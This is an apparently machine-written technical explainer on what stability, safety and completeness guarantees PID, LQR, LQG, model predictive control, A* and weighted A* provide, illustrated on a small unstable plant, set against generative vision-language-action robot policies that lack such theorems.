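# Formal guarantees in classical control and planning, and how far generative models can regain them

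## What counts as a formal guarantee, and what are the systems being compared?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics concerned with making physical systems behave as intended, such as keeping an aircraft level or a robot arm on its path. Motion planning, a related field in computer science, is about finding a route from a start to a goal without hitting anything. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, a system run by one of the standard controllers (PID control, the linear-quadratic regulator or LQR, and model predictive control) settles at its target. They have also proved conditions under which the standard planners, the graph search A* and the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), find a path.

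In the last few years, roboticists have begun using generative models, which are neural networks that learn from recorded examples to produce new outputs of the same kind. Chatbots and image generators also run on generative models. Robots that use them can follow a written instruction about objects they have never handled before, which an LQR controller cannot do, but these models come with no comparable theorem.

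### The plant and the loop

Control engineers call the physical system they want to control the plant. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with the actions still to come, determines what happens next. For a cart on rails these are its position and speed. An action, or input, is whatever the controller can set, such as the torque of a motor. A very small plant is enough to show most of the difficulties:

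dx/dt = 2x + u

Here x is the state, u is the action, and the target is x = 0. Without control (u = 0), the plant is unstable, and any deviation from zero doubles about every 0.35 seconds.

The remedy is feedback, which means measuring the state and choosing each action based on the measurement. The rule u = −3x turns the equation into dx/dt = −x, and the deviation decays toward zero. Plant and controller now form a closed loop, in which each action depends on the latest measurement and each measurement depends on earlier actions. The alternative is to compute a whole schedule of actions beforehand and carry it out without measuring the state. If the schedule is exactly right for a start at 0.400 but the true start is 0.401, the error of 0.001 also doubles every 0.35 seconds, and after three seconds the state is off by 0.4.

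Real motors have limits, so let u lie between −1 and 1. From x = 0.4, full effort gives dx/dt = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the state returns to zero in 0.8 seconds. From x = 0.6, full effort gives dx/dt = 1.2 − 1 = +0.2, and the state keeps growing. At x = 0.5, full effort only holds the state still. No controller can bring this plant back to zero from x ≥ 0.5 or x ≤ −0.5. This follows only from the equation and the limit on u, so it applies to a neural network of any size as well as to a two-line formula. Any guarantee of recovery for this plant can therefore cover at most the states strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.

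A controller acts moment by moment, while a planner searches for a whole path before the robot moves, such as a route through a building to a distant room that avoids the walls and stairs. Many robots use a planner to find the path and a controller to stay on it.

### What a theorem covers

A formal guarantee is a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds for every case in this set". For the small plant, one such theorem is that if the plant obeys dx/dt = 2x + u exactly, and the controller measures x exactly and without delay, then the rule u = −3x, with u limited to the range −1 to 1, brings the state to zero from every starting state strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.

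The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. If the true coefficient is 2.5 instead of 2, the same rule still works, but only from starts within 0.4 of zero. If it is 3.5, the rule leaves dx/dt = 0.5x near the target, and the state drifts away from zero unless it starts exactly there. The theorem is still true, but it assumes a coefficient of 2, so it doesn't apply to this plant.

The theorem can establish any of several properties, and proving one usually does not prove another.

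Asymptotic stability means that states that start near the target stay near it and converge to it. Safety, in the sense that control theorists most often use, means forward invariance: a system that starts inside a given set never leaves it. A system can have either property without the other. Under the rule u = −2x, dx/dt is zero, so the state stays wherever it started. Every interval within the recoverable region is then forward invariant, but no state that starts away from the target converges to it. Conversely, a car that reliably returns to the centre of its lane can still swing over the kerb on the way.

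A planner is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists and otherwise reports, in finite time, that none does. Planners that sample randomly usually have a weaker property called probabilistic completeness. This means that if a solution exists, the probability that the planner has found one approaches 1 as the number of samples increases. If such a planner fails to find a solution, that does not prove that none exists, because it may have drawn too few samples.

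Soundness means that whatever a system outputs, or a checker accepts, satisfies the stated property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a planner that never returns a path is sound. Achieving both soundness and completeness is hard.

Optimality means that no permitted alternative has a lower cost, so an optimal solution can still be a bad one if the cost function omits something that matters. If the cost for the small plant counts only control effort, the optimal action is u = 0, which has zero cost but lets the state grow without bound.

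### Every case, or most cases

Each property above is a worst-case statement when it holds for every member of a set, so one bad start is enough to refute it. An average over a distribution is a different kind of claim. If starting states are drawn uniformly from between −0.51 and 0.51, the cut-off rule from before succeeds about 98% of the time, even though it fails every time from 0.505. If they are drawn uniformly from between 0.45 and 0.55, the success rate is 50% with the same controller and plant.

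Averages can appear in theorems too. "With starts drawn from this distribution, the controller succeeds with a probability of at least 98%" is a perfectly rigorous statement if somebody has proved it. But the distribution has then become one of the assumptions, and it can be false in the same way as the coefficient in the equation. (What happens to learned models in unfamiliar conditions is a large subject, which comes later.)

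### How a generative policy turns noise into an action

A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations. A generative policy samples its actions from a distribution fitted to demonstrations, usually recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as a function of a random noise sample and the context, meaning what the model has extracted from images, instruction and history. The output may be a joint velocity, a torque, a target pose or an action chunk, which is a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out without replanning.

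The noise is there because people do the same task in different ways. Some go left around an obstacle and some go right. A network that learned to output the average action would steer between the two, into the obstacle. A generative policy can turn some noise samples into "left" and others into "right".

Diffusion models do this by learning to remove noise. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Reddi, 2024) explains that training adds random noise to the data step by step until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to predict the noise at each step. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and refines it a little at a time. In a diffusion policy, the data are actions, and the camera image guides the refinement.

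Flow matching, a close relative, is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that at x = 0.3 the demonstrator of the small plant chose u = −0.9. Training goes like this:

1. Draw a random number, say 0.7.
2. Pick a point on the straight line from the noise to the demonstrated action. Halfway along is −0.1.
3. Give the network that point, the fraction of the way along (0.5) and the state (0.3), and have it predict the direction of travel, which is −0.9 − 0.7 = −1.6.
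4. Adjust the network to shrink the squared error of its prediction, and repeat with other noise, other fractions and other demonstrations.

At run time there is no demonstrated action to aim at. The policy draws fresh noise, asks the network for a direction, takes a small step, and asks again. If it starts from 0.7 and training has gone well, ten steps of −0.16 take it to −0.9, and the robot applies that action. In symbols, with a for the demonstrated action, z for the noise, t for the fraction and c for the context, training minimises the average of

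‖ v(z + t(a − z), t, c) − (a − z) ‖²

over all the demonstrations and all the random draws, where v is the network. A diffusion policy minimises a similar average, with the added noise as the thing to predict.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a generative policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The name comes from Google's RT-2 of July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how RT-2 worked. The model received the current camera image and an instruction, such as to move a drink can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. It output a string of numbers that encoded a new position, angle and opening for the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task. This is a closed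 loop in the control engineer's sense, but it lacks an equation for the plant.

Google's team started with a model that had already learned from text and images on the web, then trained it on more than 130,000 demonstrations that people had recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. The robot data contained nothing about Taylor Swift, so the model's knowledge of her came from the web. The main attraction of VLAs is that they can use such knowledge to control a robot's movements.

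RT-2 generated its actions as text, but many newer models generate them with a separate component, often called the action head or action expert. In the design that *GroundingPI* (2026) follows, a large pretrained model encodes the image and the instruction once, and a smaller network uses this encoding and the robot's state to refine a noisy action chunk into continuous commands.

### Language models as planners

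A language model can also write the plan and leave the movement to another system. Google's PaLM-E, the direct forerunner of RT-2, worked this way. According to Lee, it produced commands in plain English, such as to move the blue block to the left, and a second, smaller model on the robot translated them into motion. This approach is appealing because the language model can supply common sense. Jabbour and Reddi give the example of cleaning a kitchen, where a robot has to put soap on the sponge before it wipes the surface. With a model trained on enough text about kitchens, nobody needs to write that rule down.

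The model produces its plan one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its basic training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. This rewards plans that read like the ones people write, but the average does not depend on whether this particular kitchen has any soap.

### What the training objective leaves open

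So each of these models minimises an average over data. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a score, but this usually aims for a high average score too. A very good average can include very bad individual cases. Soh and Lim point out that a model that is highly capable on average can still occasionally produce a nonsensical action, and that the risk grows when many robots run for a long time.

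The gap can be wider than it looks, because the average measures how closely a policy matches the demonstrations, not how the plant responds to its actions. A policy could copy the cut-off rule perfectly except between x = 0.20 and x = 0.21, where it pushes the wrong way, with u = +1. If the demonstrations cover the recoverable region evenly, the mistake affects 1% of them, and the mean squared error is about 0.026. In the closed loop, though, every trajectory that starts above 0.21 has to pass through that strip to reach zero, and the wrong push holds it at the strip's upper edge. Trajectories that start inside the strip end up there too, so about 30% of all starts never reach the target.

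A low training loss does not guarantee how a generative policy will behave in closed loop, so any such guarantee requires a separate analysis. The policy may still work well without one.

### Systems in use in 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable VLA. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers with a 96% success rate. One Gemini model kept track of the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands, so the system kept the old division between planner and controller but used a learned model for each.

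The project is still a proof of concept. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), noted that DeepMind had not disclosed how many trials it ran, how long the task took or how fast the line moved. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000, and the larger sample would justify much more confidence in that rate.

Other companies are past the trial stage. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the warehouse-robot maker Nomagic runs a VLA in live warehouses and says it has halved the number of times a person has to step in because of the robot. The developer Physical Intelligence rents out its models over the internet for other firms to adapt to their own machines. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) includes a commercial deployment in which a wheel loader fills a dump truck with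 no operator inside. The company found that it could improve performance in much the same way from task to task, by collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot, and using the failures to decide what data to collect next. A classical control engineer would also test the loader, but would normally start by writing down an equation for it.

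## What do PID, LQR and model predictive control guarantee?

An engineer who has an equation for the plant can try to prove how the closed loop will behave. A PID controller contains no model of the plant, so the engineer uses the equation only to analyse the closed loop. LQR computes its gains from a linear model, and model predictive control runs a model forward every time it picks an action.

### PID control

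PID is short for proportional-integral-derivative. With e for the error (the target minus the measured value), the controller sets

u = kp·e + ki·∫e dt + kd·de/dt

The proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to how quickly the error is changing. The engineer chooses the constants kp, ki and kd, called the gains. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. Most PID controllers leave out the derivative term, partly because it amplifies measurement noise. In more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% of the controllers were proportional-integral (PI) and 3.7% used all three terms.

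For the small plant from before, dx/dt = 2x + u, the target is zero, so e = −x. Suppose that a constant push d, such as a slope or a steady wind, also acts on it. With z for the integral of x, the closed loop under PI control is

dx/dt = 2x − kp·x − ki·z + d, with dz/dt = x

Differentiating once more removes the constant d:

d²x/dt² + (kp − 2)·dx/dt + ki·x = 0

The solutions are built from terms of the form e^(st), where s is a root of s² + (kp − 2)s + ki = 0. The state decays to zero from every starting point exactly when both roots have negative real parts. The roots add up to −(kp − 2) and multiply to ki. Real roots are both negative exactly when their product is positive and their sum is negative. If the roots are a complex pair, their product is always positive and each real part is half the sum, so the real parts are negative exactly when the sum is. The loop is therefore stable exactly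 when kp > 2 and ki > 0.

These are the Routh-Hurwitz conditions for a quadratic. For a polynomial of any degree, the conditions test whether all the roots have negative real parts, using only the coefficients. For a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c, they require that a, b and c are positive and that ab > c.

The integral term is meant to remove constant errors. Under proportional control alone, the small plant settles at x = d/(kp − 2). With kp = 3 and a constant push d = 0.1, it settles 0.1 away from the target, and a higher gain shrinks this error without removing it. With the integral term, the loop can be at rest only if z has stopped changing, which requires x = 0. The stored integral then exactly cancels the push.

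Åström and Murray prove, without assuming a linear plant, that if the action and the error under integral control both settle at constant values, the error must be zero. If it were anything else, its integral would grow without limit and the action could not settle. The proof applies only if the loop settles, and showing that requires an analysis of the particular plant.

### Each plant needs its own proof

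PID as such therefore guarantees nothing. The proof belongs to one plant and one set of gains, and a small change in the plant can undo it. Take kp = 3 and ki = 10, which satisfy both conditions above. Now suppose that the motor responds with a lag of 0.1 seconds instead of instantly. The polynomial becomes

s³ + 8s² + 10(kp − 2)s + 10ki

and the cubic condition requires ki < 8(kp − 2). With kp = 3, the limit is 8, so the gains that stabilised the ideal plant make the real one oscillate more and more widely.

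Proportional control can also destabilize a plant that is stable on its own. Åström and Murray give the example of a chain of three identical lags. At a gain of 1, the output settles 50% short of its target. At a gain of 5, the shortfall drops to 17% but the response oscillates more, and at a gain of 8 the system is no longer stable. The cubic condition gives the same limit, since the polynomial is s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1 + kp and stability requires 3 × 3 > 1 + kp, or kp < 8.

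The closest result to a general theorem is that an integral term alone can control any stable plant if the engineer accepts a slow enough response. It does not apply to the small plant, which is unstable. Setting kp = 0 gives s² − 2s + ki, which fails the stability test for every ki.

### Saturation and windup

The root calculation also assumes that the motor can deliver any action the formula gives. When the formula gives a number outside the small plant's range of −1 to 1, the motor saturates, which means it stays at its limit. Calerga's *PID Windup* explains that saturation breaks the feedback loop. The integral keeps growing and can hold the motor at its limit long after the error has changed sign, a problem engineers call integral windup. Windup causes a large overshoot on most plants, but on an unstable plant it can make the controller lose control altogether.

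Take kp = 10 and ki = 64, which give the polynomial s² + 8s + 64. On paper this is a stable and reasonably well damped loop. Start it at x = 0.4 with nothing stored in the integral:

1. The formula gives u = −4. The motor delivers −1, which is enough to move the state toward zero.
2. After 0.80 seconds the state reaches zero. By then the integral of x is 0.20, so the formula gives −13 and the motor keeps pushing at −1.
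3. After 1.15 seconds the state passes −0.5 and is beyond recovery, while the formula still gives about −3.

Proportional control with the same kp and no integral recovers easily from this start. The usual remedy is an anti-windup scheme, such as freezing the integral whenever the motor is at its limit. With that change, these gains also bring the state back from 0.4. But it makes the controller nonlinear, so the root calculation no longer covers the whole run. Engineers still have to design for windup case by case. *Anti-Windup Flight Control Design for Agile Aerospace Vehicles* (Pszczolkowski, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) works out a scheme for aircraft whose actuators have limited speed.

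A closed loop with an unstable component is only locally stable, which Stein (2003) lists among the basic facts of control. As with the small plant, a large enough disturbance pushes the state beyond what the actuators can correct. One of Stein's examples is the Saab Gripen, an unstable aircraft that depends on its controller to fly. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and Stein attributes the crash partly to the control system.

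### LQR

The linear-quadratic regulator replaces tuning by hand with an optimisation. It applies to a linear plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x can now be a list of several states and A and B are matrices. The engineer chooses weights Q and R, and the controller minimises

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt, from now to infinity

Q sets the price of being away from the target, and R sets the price of effort. To find the best controller, one solves the Riccati equation

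AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

for a positive definite matrix P and applies u = −Kx with K = R⁻¹BᵀP. If Q and R are positive definite, so that every deviation and every action costs something, and if any linear feedback at all can stabilise the plant, then such a P exists and is unique.

The proof of stability comes with the solution. The function V(x) = xᵀPx is the lowest cost that any controller can achieve from state x, and along the closed loop

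dV/dt = −xᵀ(Q + KᵀRK)x

which is negative everywhere except at the target. V is therefore a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that decreases along every trajectory. An LQR controller is stable for every linear plant that meets the conditions, which is a much more general result than anything available for PID.

With a state weight of 5 and an input weight of 1, the Riccati equation for the small plant is 4P − P² + 5 = 0, which has solutions 5 and −1. The positive solution gives the gain K = 5, so the closed loop is dx/dt = 2x − 5x = −3x. The Lyapunov function is V = 5x², which falls at the rate 30x².

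### How much error LQR tolerates

Suppose that the motor delivers m times the action it should. The same Lyapunov function then changes at the rate

dV/dt = −xᵀ(Q + (2m − 1)KᵀRK)x

For any m of at least one half, the right-hand side is still negative, so the loop is stable. An LQR controller therefore tolerates a gain that has fallen to half its design value or risen by any factor. For the small plant, the rate is −(5 + 25(2m − 1))x², which is negative exactly when m > 0.4. The closed loop dx/dt = (2 − 5m)x decays for the same values of m, so it tolerates a slightly larger drop in gain than the theorem guarantees.

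The MIT lecture *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives a stronger result that also covers timing errors. Let the plant's true response at each frequency be 1 + δ times the modelled one, where δ is a complex number. The loop stays stable for every δ with a real part of at least −0.5. This includes extra phase lags of up to 60 degrees, or one sixth of a cycle. For the small plant the margin is 66 degrees, so the loop tolerates a delay of about 0.25 seconds.

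The theorem requires that Q and R be positive definite, the cost have no cross-term between state and action, the plant have a single input, and the controller measure the full state. The margins cover errors in the action on its way into the plant, but not an error in one coefficient inside the plant, which MIT analyzes separately. The small plant tolerates any increase in gain when there is no delay, but with a delay of 0.1 seconds, which is well within the margin, it becomes unstable once the gain is about 2.9 times its design value.

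In an ideal LQR loop with one input, feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. That is only possible because the theory lets the controller respond at unlimited speed. Stein explains what happens on real hardware, using a result of Hendrik Bode's. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback scales a disturbance of frequency ω, so that values below 1 are an improvement. For every stabilising linear controller of finite bandwidth,

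∫ ln S(ω) dω = π × (the sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes)

For the small plant, the right-hand side is 2π for any controller design. If the hardware responds reliably only up to 10 radians per second, a controller that amplifies disturbances equally across that range must amplify them by a factor of 1.9. If the limit is 5 radians per second, the factor is 3.5. Stein uses this to explain why people can balance a long broomstick on one hand but not a very short one. A shorter stick falls faster, but human control works only up to about 2 cycles per second, so the amplification rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half.

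### Doyle's counterexample

LQR needs the whole state, but most machines measure only part of it, and with noise. Engineers usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model and corrects it with each new measurement. LQR combined with a Kalman filter is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. If the model is right and the noise follows a normal distribution, LQG minimises the average cost and stabilises the modelled plant. In 1978 John Doyle showed that LQG has no guaranteed stability margin.

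The counterexample has two states, of which the controller measures only one:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here y is the measurement, v is measurement noise of intensity 1, and w is a random disturbance of intensity σ. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d times the prediction error, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

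Now let the motor deliver m times the intended action while the filter goes on assuming that m = 1. The closed loop has four roots, and two of the coefficients in its polynomial are

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df

Stability requires both to be positive, so m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). Since d and f are always greater than 4, a gain that is 6.25% too high or 12.5% too low makes the loop unstable for every choice of q and σ. With q and σ both at 10,000, a gain only 0.01% too high is enough. If the controller measured both states and used the LQR gain for the same weights, the loop would stay stable under any increase in gain, or a fall to 2% of the design value.

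The result was awkward for practitioners because they commonly raised q and σ to make a design more robust. For this plant, an engineer can recover most of LQR's margin by designing the filter as though a large disturbance entered only at the motor. But the filter is then no longer optimal, and the margin isn't guaranteed until the engineer has checked the finished design.

### Model predictive control

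Model predictive control (MPC) takes limits on states and actions into account from the start. It works in time steps, with a model x⁺ = f(x, u) that gives the next state. At each step the controller measures the state x₀ and looks for the N actions that minimise

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + F(x_N)

subject to the model and the limits. The stage cost ℓ prices each step, and the terminal cost F prices the state where the plan ends. The controller applies only u₀, measures again at the next step, and solves the whole problem afresh.

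A plan that is optimal over a few steps can still fail to stabilize the plant. If each action for the small plant lasts one doubling time (0.35 seconds), the model is x⁺ = 2x + 0.5u. Suppose the stage cost is x² + u² and there is no terminal cost. With a horizon of N = 1, the optimal action is u = 0, and the state doubles at each step. With N = 2, the controller applies u = −0.8x, and the state still grows by a factor of 1.6 per step. The factor is 0.98 at N = 3, which is barely stable, and 0.61 at N = 4.

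To guarantee stability for any horizon, theorists add a terminal set, which every plan has to end in, and a terminal controller κ that could take over there. For every state x in the terminal set, two conditions must hold:

- **Invariance:** κ(x) is within the limits, and it keeps the next state in the terminal set.
- **Decrease:** F(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x)), so the terminal cost falls by at least the cost of the step.

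For the small plant, κ(x) = −3x works. It halves the state at each step, and it keeps the input within the motor's limits when x is between −1/3 and 1/3, so that interval can serve as the terminal set. The stage cost there is x² + 9x² = 10x². With F = 14x², the terminal cost falls by 10.5x² per step, which is enough to cover the stage cost.

### The proof by shifting the plan

Suppose that the controller has a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} that respects all the limits and ends at a state x_N in the terminal set. It applies u₀, and if the model is exact, the plant moves to x₁. For the next step, drop u₀ from the old plan and append the terminal controller's action:

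u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, κ(x_N)

This new plan respects the limits because its first N − 1 actions come from the old plan, and the invariance condition ensures that its last action is permitted and keeps the state in the terminal set. So if the optimisation problem has a solution now, it has one at the next step and, by induction, at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

Stability follows from comparing costs. The shifted plan saves ℓ(x₀, u₀), the cost of the step already taken, and adds

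ℓ(x_N, κ(x_N)) + F(f(x_N, κ(x_N))) − F(x_N)

which is zero or less by the decrease condition. The optimiser may find something better than the shifted plan but never has to accept anything worse. The optimal cost therefore falls by at least ℓ(x₀, u₀) at every step and serves as a Lyapunov function. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, also require that the optimal cost be small near the target, so that states that start close stay close.

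With N = 2 and x = 0.4, one permitted plan is −1 followed by −0.9, which takes the state to 0.3 and then 0.15. Its cost is 1.16 + 0.90 + 0.315 = 2.375. At 0.3, the shifted plan is −0.9 followed by −0.45, with a cost of 1.204. The cost falls by 1.171, slightly more than the 1.16 that the proof requires.

The guarantee covers every state from which the plant can reach the terminal set in N permitted actions. For the small plant, these are the states within 0.458 of zero when N = 2 and within 0.495 when N = 5. This bound approaches 0.5 as the horizon N grows but never reaches it.

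### Terminal sets in practice

For a nonlinear plant, the designer has to find a terminal set and prove that it works. *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability* (Chen and Allgöwer, 1998) shows how to do this. The method approximates the plant near the target with a linear model and designs a linear controller for that model (LQR is a natural choice). It then computes a quadratic terminal cost and shrinks the terminal set until the approximation error is too small to invalidate the proof. The terminal controller is needed only for the proof and never has to run on the plant.

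In a simulation of an unstable plant with two states, MPC without the terminal conditions was unstable at a prediction horizon of 1.5 time units, and the shortest horizon that worked was 3.5. With the terminal conditions, a horizon of 1.5 was enough, and the computation took 37% to 56% as long.

Another way to get a proof is to drop the terminal conditions and use a long horizon. Grüne explains in *Nominal Model Predictive Control* that a long enough horizon guarantees stability if the cost of the best plan never exceeds a fixed multiple of the lowest possible stage cost at the current state. Recursive feasibility is harder to prove this way because it generally requires showing that the permitted states contain a suitable invariant set.

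Industrial practice is looser than either theory. *Robust and Stochastic MPC* (Mayne, 2015) reports that the process industries, the largest users of MPC, generally omit the terminal constraint. They also soften their limits on states, so the optimiser can break a limit but incurs a penalty for doing so. One reason for omitting the terminal constraint is that industrial problems can have hundreds of states and thousands of constraints, and nobody can reliably compute the usual kind of terminal set at that size. One reason for softening the limits is that a hard limit can leave the optimiser with no solution when the plant differs from the model. Soft limits ensure that the optimiser always has a solution, but they remove the guarantee that the state stays within its limits.

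### When the solver runs out of time

The optimisation has to finish before the next action is due. For a nonlinear plant, the problem usually has many local minima, and the solver may not find the best plan however long it runs. Chen and Allgöwer point out that stability requires only a feasible plan, provided that each search starts from the shifted version of the previous plan.

Rawlings and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. The solver starts from the shifted plan and improves it for as long as time allows. If it finds no improvement, the controller uses the shifted plan unchanged. Inside the terminal set, the controller can switch to the terminal controller's plan when that plan has a lower objective value. A time-out then worsens performance but doesn't break stability. The algorithm still needs a feasible first plan, which can come from any source, including a generative model.

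### When the model is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the plant moves exactly as the model predicts. Suppose that the small plant starts at 0.458 with N = 2. Full effort should take it to 0.416, but an unexpected push of 0.05 leaves it at 0.466. Two more steps of full effort would only bring it to 0.364, which is outside the terminal set, so the optimiser has no solution. The state is still recoverable, since a third step would bring it to 0.228, but the controller can plan only two steps ahead. Unless the engineer has provided a fallback, it has no action to apply.

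Rawlings and colleagues prove that under suitable continuity conditions, ordinary MPC brings the state into a neighbourhood of the target and keeps it there, as long as the disturbances are small enough and the initial state is not too close to the edge of the feasible region. Their general robustness theorem establishes that a bound on the disturbances exists but doesn't give its value, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether a particular gust of wind is too strong.

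MPC also needs the full state, so on most machines it relies on an estimator. When no constraint is active and the terminal cost is the one from LQR, MPC on a linear plant takes the same action as LQR. Doyle's counterexample therefore applies to MPC too.

### Tube MPC

Robust versions of MPC build a bound on the disturbance into the design. In tube MPC, the controller plans for an imaginary plant that has no disturbances and uses feedback to hold the real plant close to it. Suppose that pushes of up to 0.05 per step can hit the small plant:

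x⁺ = 2x + 0.5u + w, with w between −0.05 and 0.05

The imaginary plant has state x̄ and planned action ū. The real motor gets u = ū − 3(x − x̄), so the difference e = x − x̄ follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If e starts within 0.1 of zero, it stays there, because half of 0.1 plus a push of at most 0.05 is at most 0.1. The real state therefore stays inside a tube of radius 0.1 around the planned path.

The feedback can use up to 0.3 of the motor's range, so the plan may use only the remaining 0.7. The plan must also stay 0.1 inside the limits on the state. The imaginary plant follows its model exactly, so the shifting argument applies to it unchanged. The real state is only guaranteed to end up within 0.1 of the target, because the pushes never stop.

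Tighter limits shrink the region the guarantee covers. If the imaginary plant starts at the measured state, the region extends at most 0.35 from zero. Rawlings and colleagues describe a better version, in which the optimiser also chooses where the imaginary plant starts, as long as the real state lies inside the tube. With a long horizon, this version covers almost every state within 0.45 of zero. No controller can guarantee more, because at 0.45 the worst push cancels the progress the motor makes at full effort. If pushes could reach 0.17, this feedback rule would need more than the motor's whole range, so the optimiser would have no feasible plan.

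For nonlinear plants, it is much harder to find a feedback rule and a tube that provably contains every disturbed path. Rawlings and colleagues suggest using a second MPC controller to follow the planned path. Mayne doubts that industry will adopt methods this complex, because the people who maintain controllers in a chemical plant are usually not control specialists and need to understand what the controller is doing.

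When a disturbance has no upper bound, as with normally distributed noise, designers have to replace a strict limit on the state with one that holds on average or with a stated probability. In 2015, Mayne found no fully satisfactory terminal conditions for this case.

| Method | Property | Assumptions | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI control of dx/dt = 2x + u | Asymptotic stability; no error from a constant push | kp > 2 and ki > 0; exact model; no limit on the action | Motor lag, saturation, windup |
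| LQR | Asymptotic stability; tolerates a gain from one half upward, or 60 degrees of phase | Linear plant; full state measured; positive definite weights; no cross-term; for these margins, a single input | Larger or combined errors, saturation |
| LQR with a Kalman filter (LQG) | Stability of the modelled plant; lowest average cost | Exact linear model; known noise | A gain error that can be as small as 0.01% |
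| MPC with terminal conditions | Recursive feasibility; asymptotic stability; states and actions within limits | Exact model; full state measured; a feasible first plan | A disturbance that leaves no feasible plan; a time-out with no shifted plan to fall back on |
| Tube MPC | Recursive feasibility; limits respected; convergence to a region around the target | Known bound on disturbances; full state measured; a feasible first plan | A disturbance above the bound |

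## What do A* and RRT guarantee?

The planner A* searches a graph, a set of nodes joined by links that each have a cost, like towns joined by roads. RRT grows a tree of short motions through continuous space by random sampling, so it needs no graph in advance. A* has the stronger guarantee, but it covers only the graph the engineer supplies.

### Why A* returns a cheapest path

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A*. For every node n it reaches, the algorithm computes

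f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the lowest cost of any route found so far from the start to n, and the heuristic h(n) estimates the cost that remains. Expanding a node means computing the cost of reaching each of its neighbours through it. A node is open if A* has reached it but not yet expanded it. At each step, A* takes the open node with the lowest f. If that node is the goal, A* stops. Otherwise, it expands the node.

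The heuristic must never overestimate the length of the shortest path to the goal. Straight-line distance meets this condition on a road map because no road can be shorter. For example, suppose a map has a start S, a goal G and two towns, A and B. The road from S to A has length 2 and the road from A to G has length 8, while S to B is 5 and B to G is 3. The straight-line distance to G is 3 from both towns.

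1. A* expands S, which gives f(A) = 2 + 3 = 5 and f(B) = 5 + 3 = 8.
2. It expands A and reaches the goal at a cost of 10, so f(G) = 10.
3. It does not stop yet, because B has a lower f. It expands B and reaches the goal at a cost of 8.
4. The goal now has the lowest f, so A* stops and returns the route through B.

If the heuristic had estimated the remaining cost from B as 6 instead of 3, f(B) would have been 11. A* would then have taken the goal at step 3 and returned the route that costs 10.

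The general proof is similar. Let C* be the cost of an optimal path. Until A* stops, some open node n lies on an optimal path and has been reached at minimum cost. Initially this is the start node, and whenever A* expands such a node, the next one on the path can take its place. Since h(n) is no more than the true remaining cost, f(n) is at most C*. A goal reached by a suboptimal path has an f above C*, so A* expands n first.

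A* also eventually stops whenever a path exists, provided that each node has finitely many neighbours and every link costs at least some fixed amount δ > 0. Any node more than C*/δ links from the start then has an f above C*, so A* never expands it, and only finitely many nodes are closer. Without the lower bound on costs, the search can go on forever. For example, if an endless chain has links that cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with a heuristic of zero along it, every node on the chain costs less than 1 to reach. A* would follow the chain forever and never reach a goal that costs 2.

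If no path exists and the graph is finite, A* runs out of open nodes and can report failure, so it is complete on finite graphs. On an infinite graph with no path, it may never stop.

### Faster searches with a weaker guarantee

A* may have to expand a huge number of nodes to rule out every cheaper route. Weighted A* often expands fewer by multiplying the heuristic by a factor W > 1:

f(n) = g(n) + W·h(n)

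Weighted A* returns a path whose cost is at most W times the optimum. The proof uses the same open node on an optimal path, whose weighted f is at most W(g(n) + h(n)), and so at most W·C*. In the example with W = 2, f(A) is 8 and f(B) is 11, so the search expands A, reaches the goal at a cost of 10 and stops. This path isn't optimal, but its cost is within the limit of 16. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) extends this proof to searches that work from the start and the goal at once.

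The same argument covers any heuristic that overestimates by a factor of at most W. (A heuristic learned from data may have no such limit.)

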